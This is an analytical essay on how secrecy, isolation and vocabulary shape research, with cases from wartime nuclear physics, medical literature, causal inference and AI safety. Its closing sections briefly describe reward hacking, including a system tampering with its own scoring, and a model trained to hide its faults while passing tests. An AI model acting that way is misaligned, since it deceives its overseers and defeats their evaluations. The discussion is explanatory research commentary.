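Bothe missed the boron because much of it escapes as a gas when graphite burns, so it was not in the ash. Fermi had run into the same puzzle two weeks earlier, when his ash absorbed less than half as much as it should have. Szilard guessed that the boron was evaporating, but a physicist at the graphite company disagreed, for much the same reason as Bothe.

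The Americans had better raw material. A small Pennsylvania company made graphite from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, and in May 1942 Fermi's group used it to build a test pile with $k$ at 0.995, just short of a chain reaction. A larger company then made even purer graphite for the first working reactor, which started up that December. The best German manufacturer had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, months before Fermi had anything to keep secret. Germany was also short of coke for steel. Park and colleagues therefore consider Germany's choice of heavy water rational.

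They have the stronger case. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron in April 1941, a year after Fermi's measurement, and the German army acknowledged his finding in its February 1942 review but said that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. American secrecy therefore prolonged the confusion by a year at most. That year might still have mattered, since a Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that his company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. But the Americans ordered 250 tons, and a reactor was only one step towards a bomb.

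German secrecy may have prolonged the confusion just as much. Army Ordnance gave out reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's result. Park and colleagues calculate that Bothe would have arrived at 5.0 millibarns for carbon if he had used Hanle's boron figure and the better value for $\sigma_s$ that he used in 1944. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, used 4.9 millibarns.

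### What Flyorov learned from silence

In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the war, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April, urging him to restart Soviet research. Flyorov had a personal reason to look, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published in the *Physical Review* their discovery that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Ptak, a bookseller who blogs about old scientific papers, quotes the American physicist Herbert York as saying that the lack of any American response to the discovery was itself a sign.

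The silence was informative because American physicists had published so much on fission in 1939. If Breit's committee had let more harmless papers through, the gap would have been harder to see. Such a policy has risks, though, because scientists can misjudge which papers are harmless, as McMillan and Abelson did with theirs.

Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that there was a secret, but not how to build a bomb. The physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote in a 1995 review for The New York Review of Books that it was unclear whether Flyorov's letter alone would have made a difference. Spies had already sent Moscow a British report explaining that a bomb was feasible, which arrived in October 1941 according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The Soviet Union did nothing with it at first, partly because German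 troops were approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after intelligence about German work had also arrived.

Soviet physicists had also learned a lot from open papers. Peierls had published a method for calculating the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, after wondering whether he should. He and Otto Frisch then used the method to show the British government that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons. In Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the same paper to calculate that a bomb would need 10 kilograms, but the German invasion kept them from publishing the work. The German project never clearly worked out how much uranium a bomb would need, even though the paper was public.

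The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed everyone that an atomic bomb was possible. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein in Physics Today, describes nine physicists who wrote a book on bomb physics from public sources and ran into trouble after sending it to a publisher in 1946. They insisted that any physicist could work out its contents from the Smyth Report and recent papers. *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, a National Interest piece about Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, concludes that secrecy does little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and has stifled public debate.

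That conclusion is less convincing for technical details. Klaus Fuchs was a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He told Moscow that plutonium splits spontaneously at a high rate, which rules out a simple design. Soviet scientists could not have measured this because they had no plutonium. They also copied the American bomb, which Holloway thinks let them finish sooner. If the Americans had been able to keep such details secret, the Soviet bomb probably would have taken longer.

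### Did secrecy make the bomb project less safe?

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on compartmentalisation. The physicist Richard Feynman told the best-known story of its dangers in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. The factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the kind that splits most easily, from ordinary uranium. Most workers there did not know what they were making, and their managers knew little about how a bomb would work.

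Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited the plant and saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction in a solution needs far less uranium. The radiation from such a reaction could kill anyone nearby, even without a bomb-like explosion.

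Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the danger. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had told him that if the army objected, he should say Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how it worked. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman then explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

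Feynman was a gifted storyteller, and this memoir, told thirty years after the events, makes him look good. The physics, at least, supports his account. A sphere of uranium-235 metal surrounded by water needs a little over 20 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, whereas a solution can need only about 0.8 kilograms. In the lecture Feynman first said a tenth as much and then corrected himself to a hundredth, and the true ratio lies in between. In 1958 enriched uranium solution drained into a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived. The plant's managers understood the hazard by then, so knowing about it was not enough to prevent an accident. None of this confirms his account of how little the wartime workers knew or how the officer made his decision.

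The story also shows why compartmentalisation is especially bad for safety. Groves's staff could decide what a worker needed to know to run a machine because they had designed the job. But they would have had to foresee an accident to decide what the worker needed to know to avoid it, and the army, which asked the obvious question about quantity, didn't know enough to ask about water too.

The army fenced off Los Alamos and censored its mail, but Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium where scientists from different groups discussed the whole project. Feynman describes how such openness sped up the work of a group of young soldiers who had been running calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, and they became so keen that they invented better methods and worked through the night. They had taken nine months to finish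 three problems, and now they finished nine in three months. The ninefold increase is Feynman's own figure, and some of it probably came from practice, but the soldiers could hardly have improved a calculation whose purpose they did not know.

Openness inside the laboratory probably also made spying easier, though Fuchs worked on the design of the plutonium bomb and would have known its main secrets anyway. The Soviet project controlled information much more tightly, which led to duplicated work. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, could not tell most colleagues that he was reading stolen reports. They admired his intuition, and many believed another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Khariton's team also had to check Fuchs's information for itself, in case it was wrong.

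### Telling an enemy about locks

A nuclear power has a strong reason to want its rival's weapons to be safe, because an accidental or unauthorised launch could hit its own cities. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without the right code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, publicly explained at an arms control conference what the locks were for, but not how they worked. The Soviet Union developed its own locks, though it is hard to say how much his talk contributed.

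Later American governments were less willing to share similar technology, and in the 1990s they turned down Chinese interest in it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials considered offering locks to Pakistan but decided that the law did not allow it. They did provide training and equipment for guarding weapons. Pakistani officials, for their part, worried that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch. Many people had similarly suspected the American government of hiding a trap door in DES.

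The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares such decisions in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on the idea of a simple lock in a speech, and engineers elsewhere can work out the rest. More advanced safety systems are built into the weapon, so helping with them takes long, detailed conversations between specialists, which may reveal how the weapon itself works. A government will take that risk only if its scientists know and trust their counterparts. American and Russian weapons scientists had built such relationships by the 1990s, when they cooperated closely on the safety and security of Russia's arsenal, but relationships between Chinese and American scientists were much weaker.

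Ding's explanation fits these cases well, but there are few of them, and they differ in other ways. Russia in the 1990s was weak and no longer an enemy, and the United States feared that Russian weapons might be stolen. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which created a legal obstacle regardless of the technology. McNaughton's speech is the best evidence for the part of the theory about simple technology, because he gave it within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little. Industry bodies that pool safety reports may similarly find it easier to share the existence of a safeguard than its details.

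A government can also help a rival with civilian nuclear technology without discussing weapons. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the United States and China began to do so after their political opening in the 1970s. They worked together on nuclear power and on civil nuclear safety and security, and China, which had started late, was eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Their rivalry has since derailed official contact on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026 to keep talking.

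## Can different vocabulary alone keep researchers apart?

Different vocabulary can keep people from finding published results they would use, but it probably rarely separates researchers on its own. Groups that use different words usually also have different training, problems and aims, which are harder to change than the words.

### A treatment that nobody had suggested

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a possible treatment for Raynaud's syndrome by reading publicly available articles. The syndrome makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. One group of researchers had published evidence that fish oil has certain effects on the blood, such as making it flow more easily. Another had published evidence that similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. Nobody had connected the two findings and proposed fish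 oil as a treatment.

*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's. The two sets were logically connected, but no citations marked the connection. Swanson called such results "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that he took a treatment and a disease and looked for terms that appeared in the literature on both. He later used this method to link magnesium with migraine.

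A clinical trial soon tested the fish-oil idea. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that researchers gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, cooled their fingers in water baths and timed how long the blood kept flowing. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, but not in those with the secondary kind. Among primary patients who had an attack in the first test, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 patients on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil.

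In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson welcomed an early report of the trial as support for his argument. He didn't claim to have prompted the trial, so specialists may have found the link without him.

Later evidence was less encouraging. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled trials of several treatments for Raynaud's, including three trials of fatty acids like those in fish oil, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. Most of the trials were old and of poor quality, so fish oil may still help some patients. Swanson did find an argument that two fields had missed, but the oversight may have done patients little harm.

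These two fields stayed separate because their researchers had no reason to read one another's papers, not because their vocabulary differed. Swanson's method depends on terms that both literatures share, so each group could have understood the other's work.

It is hard to give a reason in advance for pursuing a particular link, because most possible links lead nowhere. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes an early computer search that listed everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's and ranked it by the number of shared relationships. Fish oil ranked 1,025th. On the list for migraine, magnesium ranked 166th. A language model can now read the arguments instead of counting connections, which should make the search take much less work, but researchers still have to run trials to test the links it finds.

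### One effect in two notations

Causal inference is a better test of whether notation can divide researchers, because its researchers work on the same problem. They want to learn from data what would happen if someone took a particular action. Many statisticians and economists write the effects of actions as potential outcomes, following Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Many computer scientists and some epidemiologists draw graphs, following Judea Pearl.

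Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare the notations using a job-training programme. People with more education are more likely to join, and more likely to find work whether they join or not. Suppose the programme had these results for 200 people:

| | Joined | Of these, found work | Did not join | Of these, found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More education | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
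| Less education | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 74 (74%) | 100 | 38 (38%) |

Employment was 36 percentage points higher among people who joined the programme than among those who didn't. But most of those who joined had more education, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training with the effect of schooling.

In the first notation, every person has two potential outcomes. $Y(1)$ is what happens if they join and $Y(0)$ is what happens if they don't, with 1 for finding work and 0 for not finding it. Nobody can observe both. Let $A$ be whether the person joined and $L$ their level of education. The key assumption is that among people with the same education, joining is unrelated to their potential outcomes:

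$$A \perp Y(a) \mid L$$

The statistician can then use the people who joined to estimate what would have happened to everyone else with the same education. Each level of education makes up half of the 200 people, so

$$E[Y(1)] = 0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.65$$
$$E[Y(0)] = 0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.50$$

and the programme's average effect is 15 points.

Someone who prefers graphs would draw arrows from $L$ to $A$, from $L$ to $Y$ and from $A$ to $Y$. If the government made everyone join, education would no longer affect who joined, so the arrow into $A$ would disappear. Pearl writes this action as $do(A=1)$. The rule for calculating its result is

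$$P(Y=1 \mid do(A=1)) = \sum_l P(L=l)\,P(Y=1 \mid A=1, L=l) = 0.65$$

and the same rule gives 0.50 for $do(A=0)$. The graph also shows why the adjustment works. The only indirect route between joining and finding work goes through education, and comparing people with the same education blocks it.

The two sides have used the same calculation. Wang and colleagues note that epidemiologists were already calling it "direct standardization" in 1844. James Robins, one of Wang's coauthors, published a much more general version in 1986 as the g-formula. Other researchers then discovered that version independently and gave it two more names, the manipulation theorem and the truncation formula. Robins has an interest in saying his came first, but the publication dates support the claim.

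### What each notation makes easier

Some questions are easier to write in one notation than in the other. A government deciding whether to keep the programme may care only about the people who chose to join. Of those, 80% had more education and gained 10 points, and 20% had less education and gained 20 points, so the average gain was 12. In potential-outcomes notation, this average is $E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid A=1]$. Wang and colleagues point out that the $do$ notation cannot express it directly.

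Economists also rely on assumptions that are awkward to draw in a graph. Suppose that the government sends some people a letter inviting them to train, and that the letter never discourages anyone from training. Potential outcomes notation can express this in one line, by stating that each person's $A$ with the letter is at least as large as without it. An ordinary arrow from the letter to $A$ shows only that the letter may have some effect. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, gives this kind of assumption as one of several reasons why economists prefer potential outcomes. Another is that their standard research designs involve few variables, so a graph adds little.

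Graphs are most useful when there are many variables. In a 2019 interview, Pearl defended the kind of model behind his graphs by saying that it captures the knowledge researchers actually have without committing them to numerical assumptions. Imbens has worked with Rubin and mostly uses potential outcomes, but he agrees that graphs simplify questions about complicated systems.

*Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples that favour each side. The potential outcomes framework can easily handle background variables that influence each other in a loop, as signals in cells often do, whereas the standard graph doesn't allow loops. Graphs work better when many hidden causes overlap. Without a graph, a researcher would have to list every independence assumption by hand and repeat the whole derivation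 if one changed.

Notation mattered most in a dispute about which variables to adjust for. Rubin's side favoured adjusting for everything measured before the treatment. Pearl, in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, warned that this can create bias where there was none.

Gorbach and colleagues illustrate the danger with a study of whether very premature birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes. The study included only mothers without diabetes. Suppose that poverty makes both premature birth and diabetes in the mother more likely, and that some genes raise the risk of diabetes in both mother and child. Poor mothers who have avoided diabetes will tend to have protective genes, which they pass on. Their babies are also more often premature, so premature birth will look safer than it is. Leaving out mothers with diabetes creates a correlation between poverty and genes, although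 neither affects the other.

This pattern is easy to spot in a graph because two arrows meet at the mother's diabetes. Potential outcomes notation can express the same problem but doesn't make it obvious. Gorbach and colleagues built an extreme example in which adjusting for such a variable shrinks an effect from 16 percentage points to 6.

Rubin was not persuaded. According to *Confounder Selection* (2022), he wrote in 2009 that he could think of no credible real case in which he would knowingly leave such a variable unbalanced between the groups he was comparing. Several simulation studies have since suggested that the bias is usually small in practice. The two men could understand each other's work, and by this point they were disagreeing about how often strong patterns of this kind occur, a question they could not settle by using either notation.

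Researchers who learned both notations did benefit. In 2013 Thomas Richardson and Robins introduced a graph that splits $A$ into two points. One point keeps the arrows into $A$ and represents what people would have chosen. The other keeps the arrows out of $A$ and is fixed at a value $a$, so everything it affects becomes a potential outcome such as $Y(a)$. This lets researchers read the statistician's assumptions off the computer scientist's graph. Pearl had claimed in his textbook that a certain independence does not follow from one complicated graph, but Wang and colleagues show with the combined notation that it does.

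Economists have still been slow to use graphs, and Imbens mostly blames a lack of convincing applications. He complains that books on graphs rely on toy models, which can look like "a set of solutions in search of problems". He contrasts graphs with regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as the mark needed for a scholarship. Psychologists developed it in the early 1960s, but economists hardly knew of it until the early 2000s, when several studies showed that it was useful. It is now standard in economics courses.

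The method was public, and economists had no trouble understanding it once they looked at it, but the delay still lasted about forty years. Like the British mathematicians who could have learned Leibniz's notation, they needed a reason to make the effort.

Backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, also appeared in several fields under different names. To improve a network, a computer must work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Testing a million parameters one at a time would take a million runs. Backpropagation calculates all the effects in one forward pass and one backward pass. The engineers Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used the idea around 1960 to plan flight paths, and control theorists speak of adjoint variables. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described it in 1970 as a way to analyse rounding errors, and numerical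 analysts call it reverse-mode differentiation. Paul Werbos described it in a 1974 thesis and later proposed using it for neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised that use in 1986. The different names made the earlier work harder to find, but few people were training neural networks in the 1970s and computers were slow, so finding it sooner might not have helped much.

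### Are AI safety and AI ethics divided by their words?

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. This figure needs a baseline, as the biologists' citations did, and Roytburg and Miller used the same kind of shuffled-label test to get one. They kept the co-author network fixed and reassigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random 1,000 times. If the real figure is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the shape of the network and the sizes of the two groups can't explain it.

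The 83.1% passes this test easily. Roytburg and Miller don't report the average shuffled figure, but we can estimate it. Among authors with at least two papers whose keywords all came from one field, 55% were in safety and 45% in ethics, so two labels drawn at random would match about half the time ($0.55^2 + 0.45^2 \approx 0.5$).

Their result about bridges between the fields is much weaker. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results count authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains linking the two fields. When the labels are shuffled, the figure is 86.4%. In most co-authorship networks, a few prolific people provide most of the links between groups, and the boundary between safety and ethics adds little to that concentration.

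The distance between the fields is also modest. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected this closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

Even the 83.1% is probably too high, because the labels come from the papers. Two people who write a safety paper together both get more safety keywords, which makes them more likely to get the same label. Shuffling the labels removes this connection, so the test can't correct for it.

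Roytburg and Miller's study also can't show whether vocabulary divides researchers, because it used vocabulary to sort their papers. They drew up 114 terms for safety and 102 for ethics. "Scalable oversight" and "AI control" count towards safety, while "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control" count towards ethics, so two papers about keeping a person in charge of an AI system could be placed in different fields because of their wording. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, agreeing with human judges more than 90% of the time, but this step didn't change how the keywords sorted the rest.

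Roytburg and Miller also seem to have left out authors who had used keywords from both fields, or assigned each of them to one side, when calculating the headline figure of 83.1%. These mixed authors make up about half of those with at least two papers. Safety researchers have 73.5% of their collaborations with others in safety, and ethics researchers have 68.2% of theirs with others in ethics. These percentages combine to exactly 83.1% if all the remaining collaborations are between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, with none involving a separate mixed group.

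The study also covers only conference proceedings, not preprints, forum posts or company reports. The true divide could be wider than the study found if people who write on forums rarely work with ethicists, or narrower if the two groups argue with each other there.

### Disagreements that a dictionary would not settle

Some of the distance between safety and ethics researchers comes from real disagreement. Many ethics researchers think that attention to human extinction draws money and talent away from harms that are already happening, often to people with little power. They consider it unjust to ask those people to wait until a speculative danger has passed. Safety researchers can reply that a catastrophe would harm everyone, including those people, and that work to prevent it must start before the danger is obvious. The two sides understand each other but give different weight to present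 and future harms and to different kinds of evidence.

Safety and ethics researchers also disagree about what counts as a solution. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to treat a failure as a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the institutions that built the system and ask whose values the objective represents. A demand for justice may give an engineer no guidance on how to train a model, and ethics researchers would see no improvement in a model that reliably follows unfair instructions.

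Terms that look equivalent can differ in these ways. Roytburg and Miller pair "transparency" in ethics with "interpretability" in safety. Transparency usually means that someone who was refused a loan, for example, can learn why, while interpretability usually means that a researcher can find out what is happening inside a model. A method could help the researcher without doing anything for the loan applicant. Roytburg and Miller also pair "accountability", which is largely about who answers for a harm, with "scalable oversight", which is largely about how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot easily check.

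### One problem, two names

Alignment researchers and other machine-learning researchers also use different names for similar problems. Alignment researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system learns a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Other machine-learning researchers had long studied a similar failure under names such as shortcut learning and spurious correlation. Their standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them and fails when a cow stands on a beach.

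The older work helps alignment researchers because it includes ways to find and remove misleading cues in training data. But the confused classifier only gives a wrong answer, while the agent runs and jumps skilfully towards the wrong place. Alignment researchers chose a new term partly to mark that difference, because a more capable system with a wrong goal could do more damage.

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. In RLHF, machine-learning researchers often call it overoptimisation. They compare it to overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its training data. The comparison points to familiar remedies, such as stopping training earlier, but is less useful for a system that deliberately tampers with its own scoring,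 which some alignment researchers also count as reward hacking.

Scalable oversight overlaps with weak supervision, the study of how to train a model on labels that are often wrong. Many weak supervision methods assume that the mistakes are roughly random and so cancel out over many examples. But people judging a very capable system may keep making the same mistake, and training would then teach the system to exploit it. An alignment researcher who had never heard of weak supervision would miss some useful statistical methods, but might rely on them too much after learning about them if they treated the two problems as the same.

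Translation between languages can blur a distinction in a similar way. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese paper on *rengong zhineng anquan*, or AI *anquan*, may be about preventing accidents, stopping hackers or both, and a translator has to choose an English word. Someone who searches only for "AI safety" could miss relevant work translated as "AI security".

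## Can some isolation help a field?

Some isolation can help a field when its researchers would otherwise all settle on the same approach too early. Simulations and several experiments with small groups show this benefit, but it depends on the problem and on how people copy one another. In most of these studies, the groups also have to share their findings eventually.

Soviet and American mathematicians developed different subjects while they were cut off from each other, which also suggests that some isolation can help a field. Philosophers and psychologists have tested the idea more directly in small artificial communities, where they control who sees whose results.

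### How sharing can make everyone drop a good method

The best-known argument for isolation comes from a model in the philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round, they use whichever method they think is better, then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. They learn nothing about the new method from using the old one, so if they all give up on the new method, they will never see evidence that could change their minds.

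In Zollman's 2010 version of the model, a belief is roughly a running tally of successes and failures. Suppose the old method works half the time and the new one works 60% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. Three researchers each start with a tally of 3 successes and 2 failures for the new method, so they all estimate its success rate at 60% and prefer it. Then one of them tests it five more times and it fails every time, an unlucky result with about a 1% chance of happening.

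If she tells the others, all three add five failures to their tallies:

$$\frac{3}{3+7} = 30\%$$

They all permanently abandon the better method. Pooling their starting tallies as well would not prevent this, because 9 successes and 11 failures still give a success rate of only 45%.

If she keeps the failures to herself, she drops the method but the other two continue. Suppose they run 30 tests between them, with the expected 18 successes and 12 failures. All three can now compare notes safely, because each tally becomes

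$$\frac{3+18}{(3+18)+(2+5+12)} = \frac{21}{40} = 52.5\%$$

and they all choose the new method. The five failures were dangerous only while there was little other evidence to set against them.

The opposite mistake corrects itself in this model. Researchers who wrongly believe in a new method keep using it, so they keep getting results that show it is worse.

Zollman simulated groups in which everyone saw everyone's results and groups arranged in a ring, where each person saw only the results of two neighbours. The ring groups found the better method more often. He also tried every possible network of up to six people. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any single link would have split the group in two.

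The most reliable networks were also slow, because they delayed the spread of good results as well as bad ones. Six-person networks found the better method between 80% and 90% of the time, and a small gain in reliability could add hundreds of rounds to the search. Zollman concludes that a community should prefer isolation if it wants accuracy above all else and more contact if it needs an answer soon.

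### How narrow the effect is

In Zollman's simulations the new method was only slightly better, with a success rate of 50.1% against 50% for the old one. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested larger differences. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared when it worked 52.5% of the time.

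This is because, at 50.1%, a batch of 1,000 trials is misleading almost half the time, so everyone in a fully connected group can easily be misled at once. At 52.5%, only about one batch in twenty is misleading, and the other researchers' results outweigh it.

Large groups also had little to gain from isolation. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12% of simulations, and the ring found it in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

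Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that isolation helps only when the groups are small, the batches of data are small and the methods are hard to tell apart. Even then, they think it would be better for researchers to be more stubborn or for the field to demand more data before giving up on a method. In the example above, a rule that nobody drops a method until the group has run 30 more tests would probably have saved the method without anyone hiding anything.

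Isolation helps most when the competing methods have almost the same success rate. A community that wrongly sticks with a 50% method when it could have used a 50.1% method loses only one success per thousand attempts. Avoiding that mistake usually isn't worth years of slower research, although it could be if each failure were a disaster.

### What happened in experiments with people

Research often involves searching among many possible solutions, and a group can settle on a decent one before anyone finds the best. Psychologists have tested whether contact between members makes this more likely, and their results conflict.

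Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) had groups search a map for its most rewarding point. They compared eight networks and found that groups did better when information could spread quickly. People in these groups even explored more than those in poorly connected ones.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, got the opposite result with a different game. They asked 144 students to develop a medicine against an imaginary virus by combining ingredients three at a time. Good combinations unlocked better ingredients along two separate paths. After the third step on a path, players could progress further only by combining the ingredient from that step with the one from the third step of the other path.

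The students played in 24 groups of six for 72 turns. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results. The other groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns each player saw only their partner's work. After that, players occasionally visited another pair for three turns.

Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both of the ingredients they needed and went on to combine them, while none of the 12 fully connected groups found both. The fully connected groups did better at first, but players copied successful ingredients so quickly that everyone ended up on one path. On average, these groups stopped improving their medicine after 35 turns.

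Separation did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths but copied the more successful one when they met.

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict between their findings and Mason and Watts's to the difference between the games. On the map, a player who was stuck could jump anywhere and might land on something better. In the medicine game, a player far along one path would have had to accept much worse results to start on the other. The medicine game therefore shows that partial isolation can help when progress depends on combining separate lines of work, but it can't show how often real research is like that, because Derex and Boyd built that dependence into the game. Players could also copy a visitor's discovery without effort, whereas a small isolated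 laboratory may struggle to learn a new technique, or may even forget one it already had.

The timing of contact may matter as much as the amount. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three a map with 25 cities and asked for the shortest route through all of them. Each person had 17 attempts. In some groups, people could see the others' routes after every attempt, in some after every third attempt, and in some never. In a second set of trials, the software also stored each person's best route so far and let them reload it with one click.

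| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Found the shortest route, with storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third attempt | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Without storage, groups with occasional contact were clearly better at finding the shortest route than groups with constant contact. They were not reliably better at this than groups with no contact, but people who never saw each other's work had worse routes on average than people with occasional contact. Even the person with the best route in a group improved most after seeing the others' worse routes, apparently by borrowing the parts they had got right.

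The difference disappeared when people could save their best route and return to it, because they then experimented less. This limits how far the result applies to science, where researchers keep their old results and seldom start from scratch.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) describes the experiment closest to AI research. Brackbill and Centola recruited 180 people skilled in statistics to choose which variables to include in a model that predicted, for instance, a company's weekly sales. With 14 variables, there were $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ possible models. In each of the eight trials, a fully connected group and a group in which people saw the work of only four neighbours were given the same problem.

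The less connected groups found the better solution in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, the chance of one kind of group winning all eight would be about 1 in 128. The less connected groups found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected groups never did. As in the medicine game, the fully connected groups were ahead at the start.

Brackbill and Centola deliberately pushed people towards quick improvement. A leader board showed them better scores, and when a new model scored worse than the old one, the software restored the old one. People who are free to pursue an idea that looks worse for a while might need isolation less. But AI researchers who compete on public benchmarks face similar pressure, though they usually have longer than the study's 15 rounds.

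Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from how people copy. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) simulated groups of 100 working on a single kind of difficult problem. Poorly connected groups did better when members copied the most successful person they could see, but well-connected groups did better when members copied whichever solution was most common among a few contacts. Under the second rule, a new solution had to gain some support before it could spread. Mason and Watts's players seem to have copied in this more cautious way. A newer simulation, *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), finds that the best network also depends on whether people copy finished solutions or work on them together.

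### Does alignment research fit these conditions?

Alignment research has some of the features that make isolation useful. Only a few companies can experiment on the most capable models, so there are few groups. The failures that matter most may be rare, which makes methods hard to compare. If one training method leads to a serious failure once in 1,000 uses and another does so twice, researchers would need many thousands of trials to tell them apart.

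A field could also drop a promising alignment method too early. If a leading company tries one on its best model and announces that it failed, outsiders may conclude that the method doesn't work, especially if they can't repeat the experiment on a model of that size. If every group then moved on, nobody would find out whether the method had only needed a better implementation or a more capable model.

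Slowness is a stronger objection to isolation in AI safety than in most sciences, because a safety method is most useful before companies release the models that need it. In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulation, the ring of 100 researchers took about a hundred times as many rounds as the connected group, and AI safety doesn't have time for a slowdown anywhere near that large.

Isolated groups in Zollman's model avoid overlooking a good method, but the most dangerous mistake in alignment is probably for every company to adopt a flawed one. In Zollman's model, users of a flawed method soon notice that it works badly. But a training method that taught an AI model to hide its faults could produce excellent test results for a long time. Separating the companies wouldn't help if they all used the same tests.

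### Independent approaches and hidden results

These studies support letting groups try different approaches, not keeping results secret. Zollman's best networks were sparse but connected, so a good method could eventually reach everyone. Derex and Boyd's pairs needed visitors before they could combine their ingredients. A company that never publishes a result is more like someone with no links, a case Zollman explicitly excludes when he recommends limiting information.

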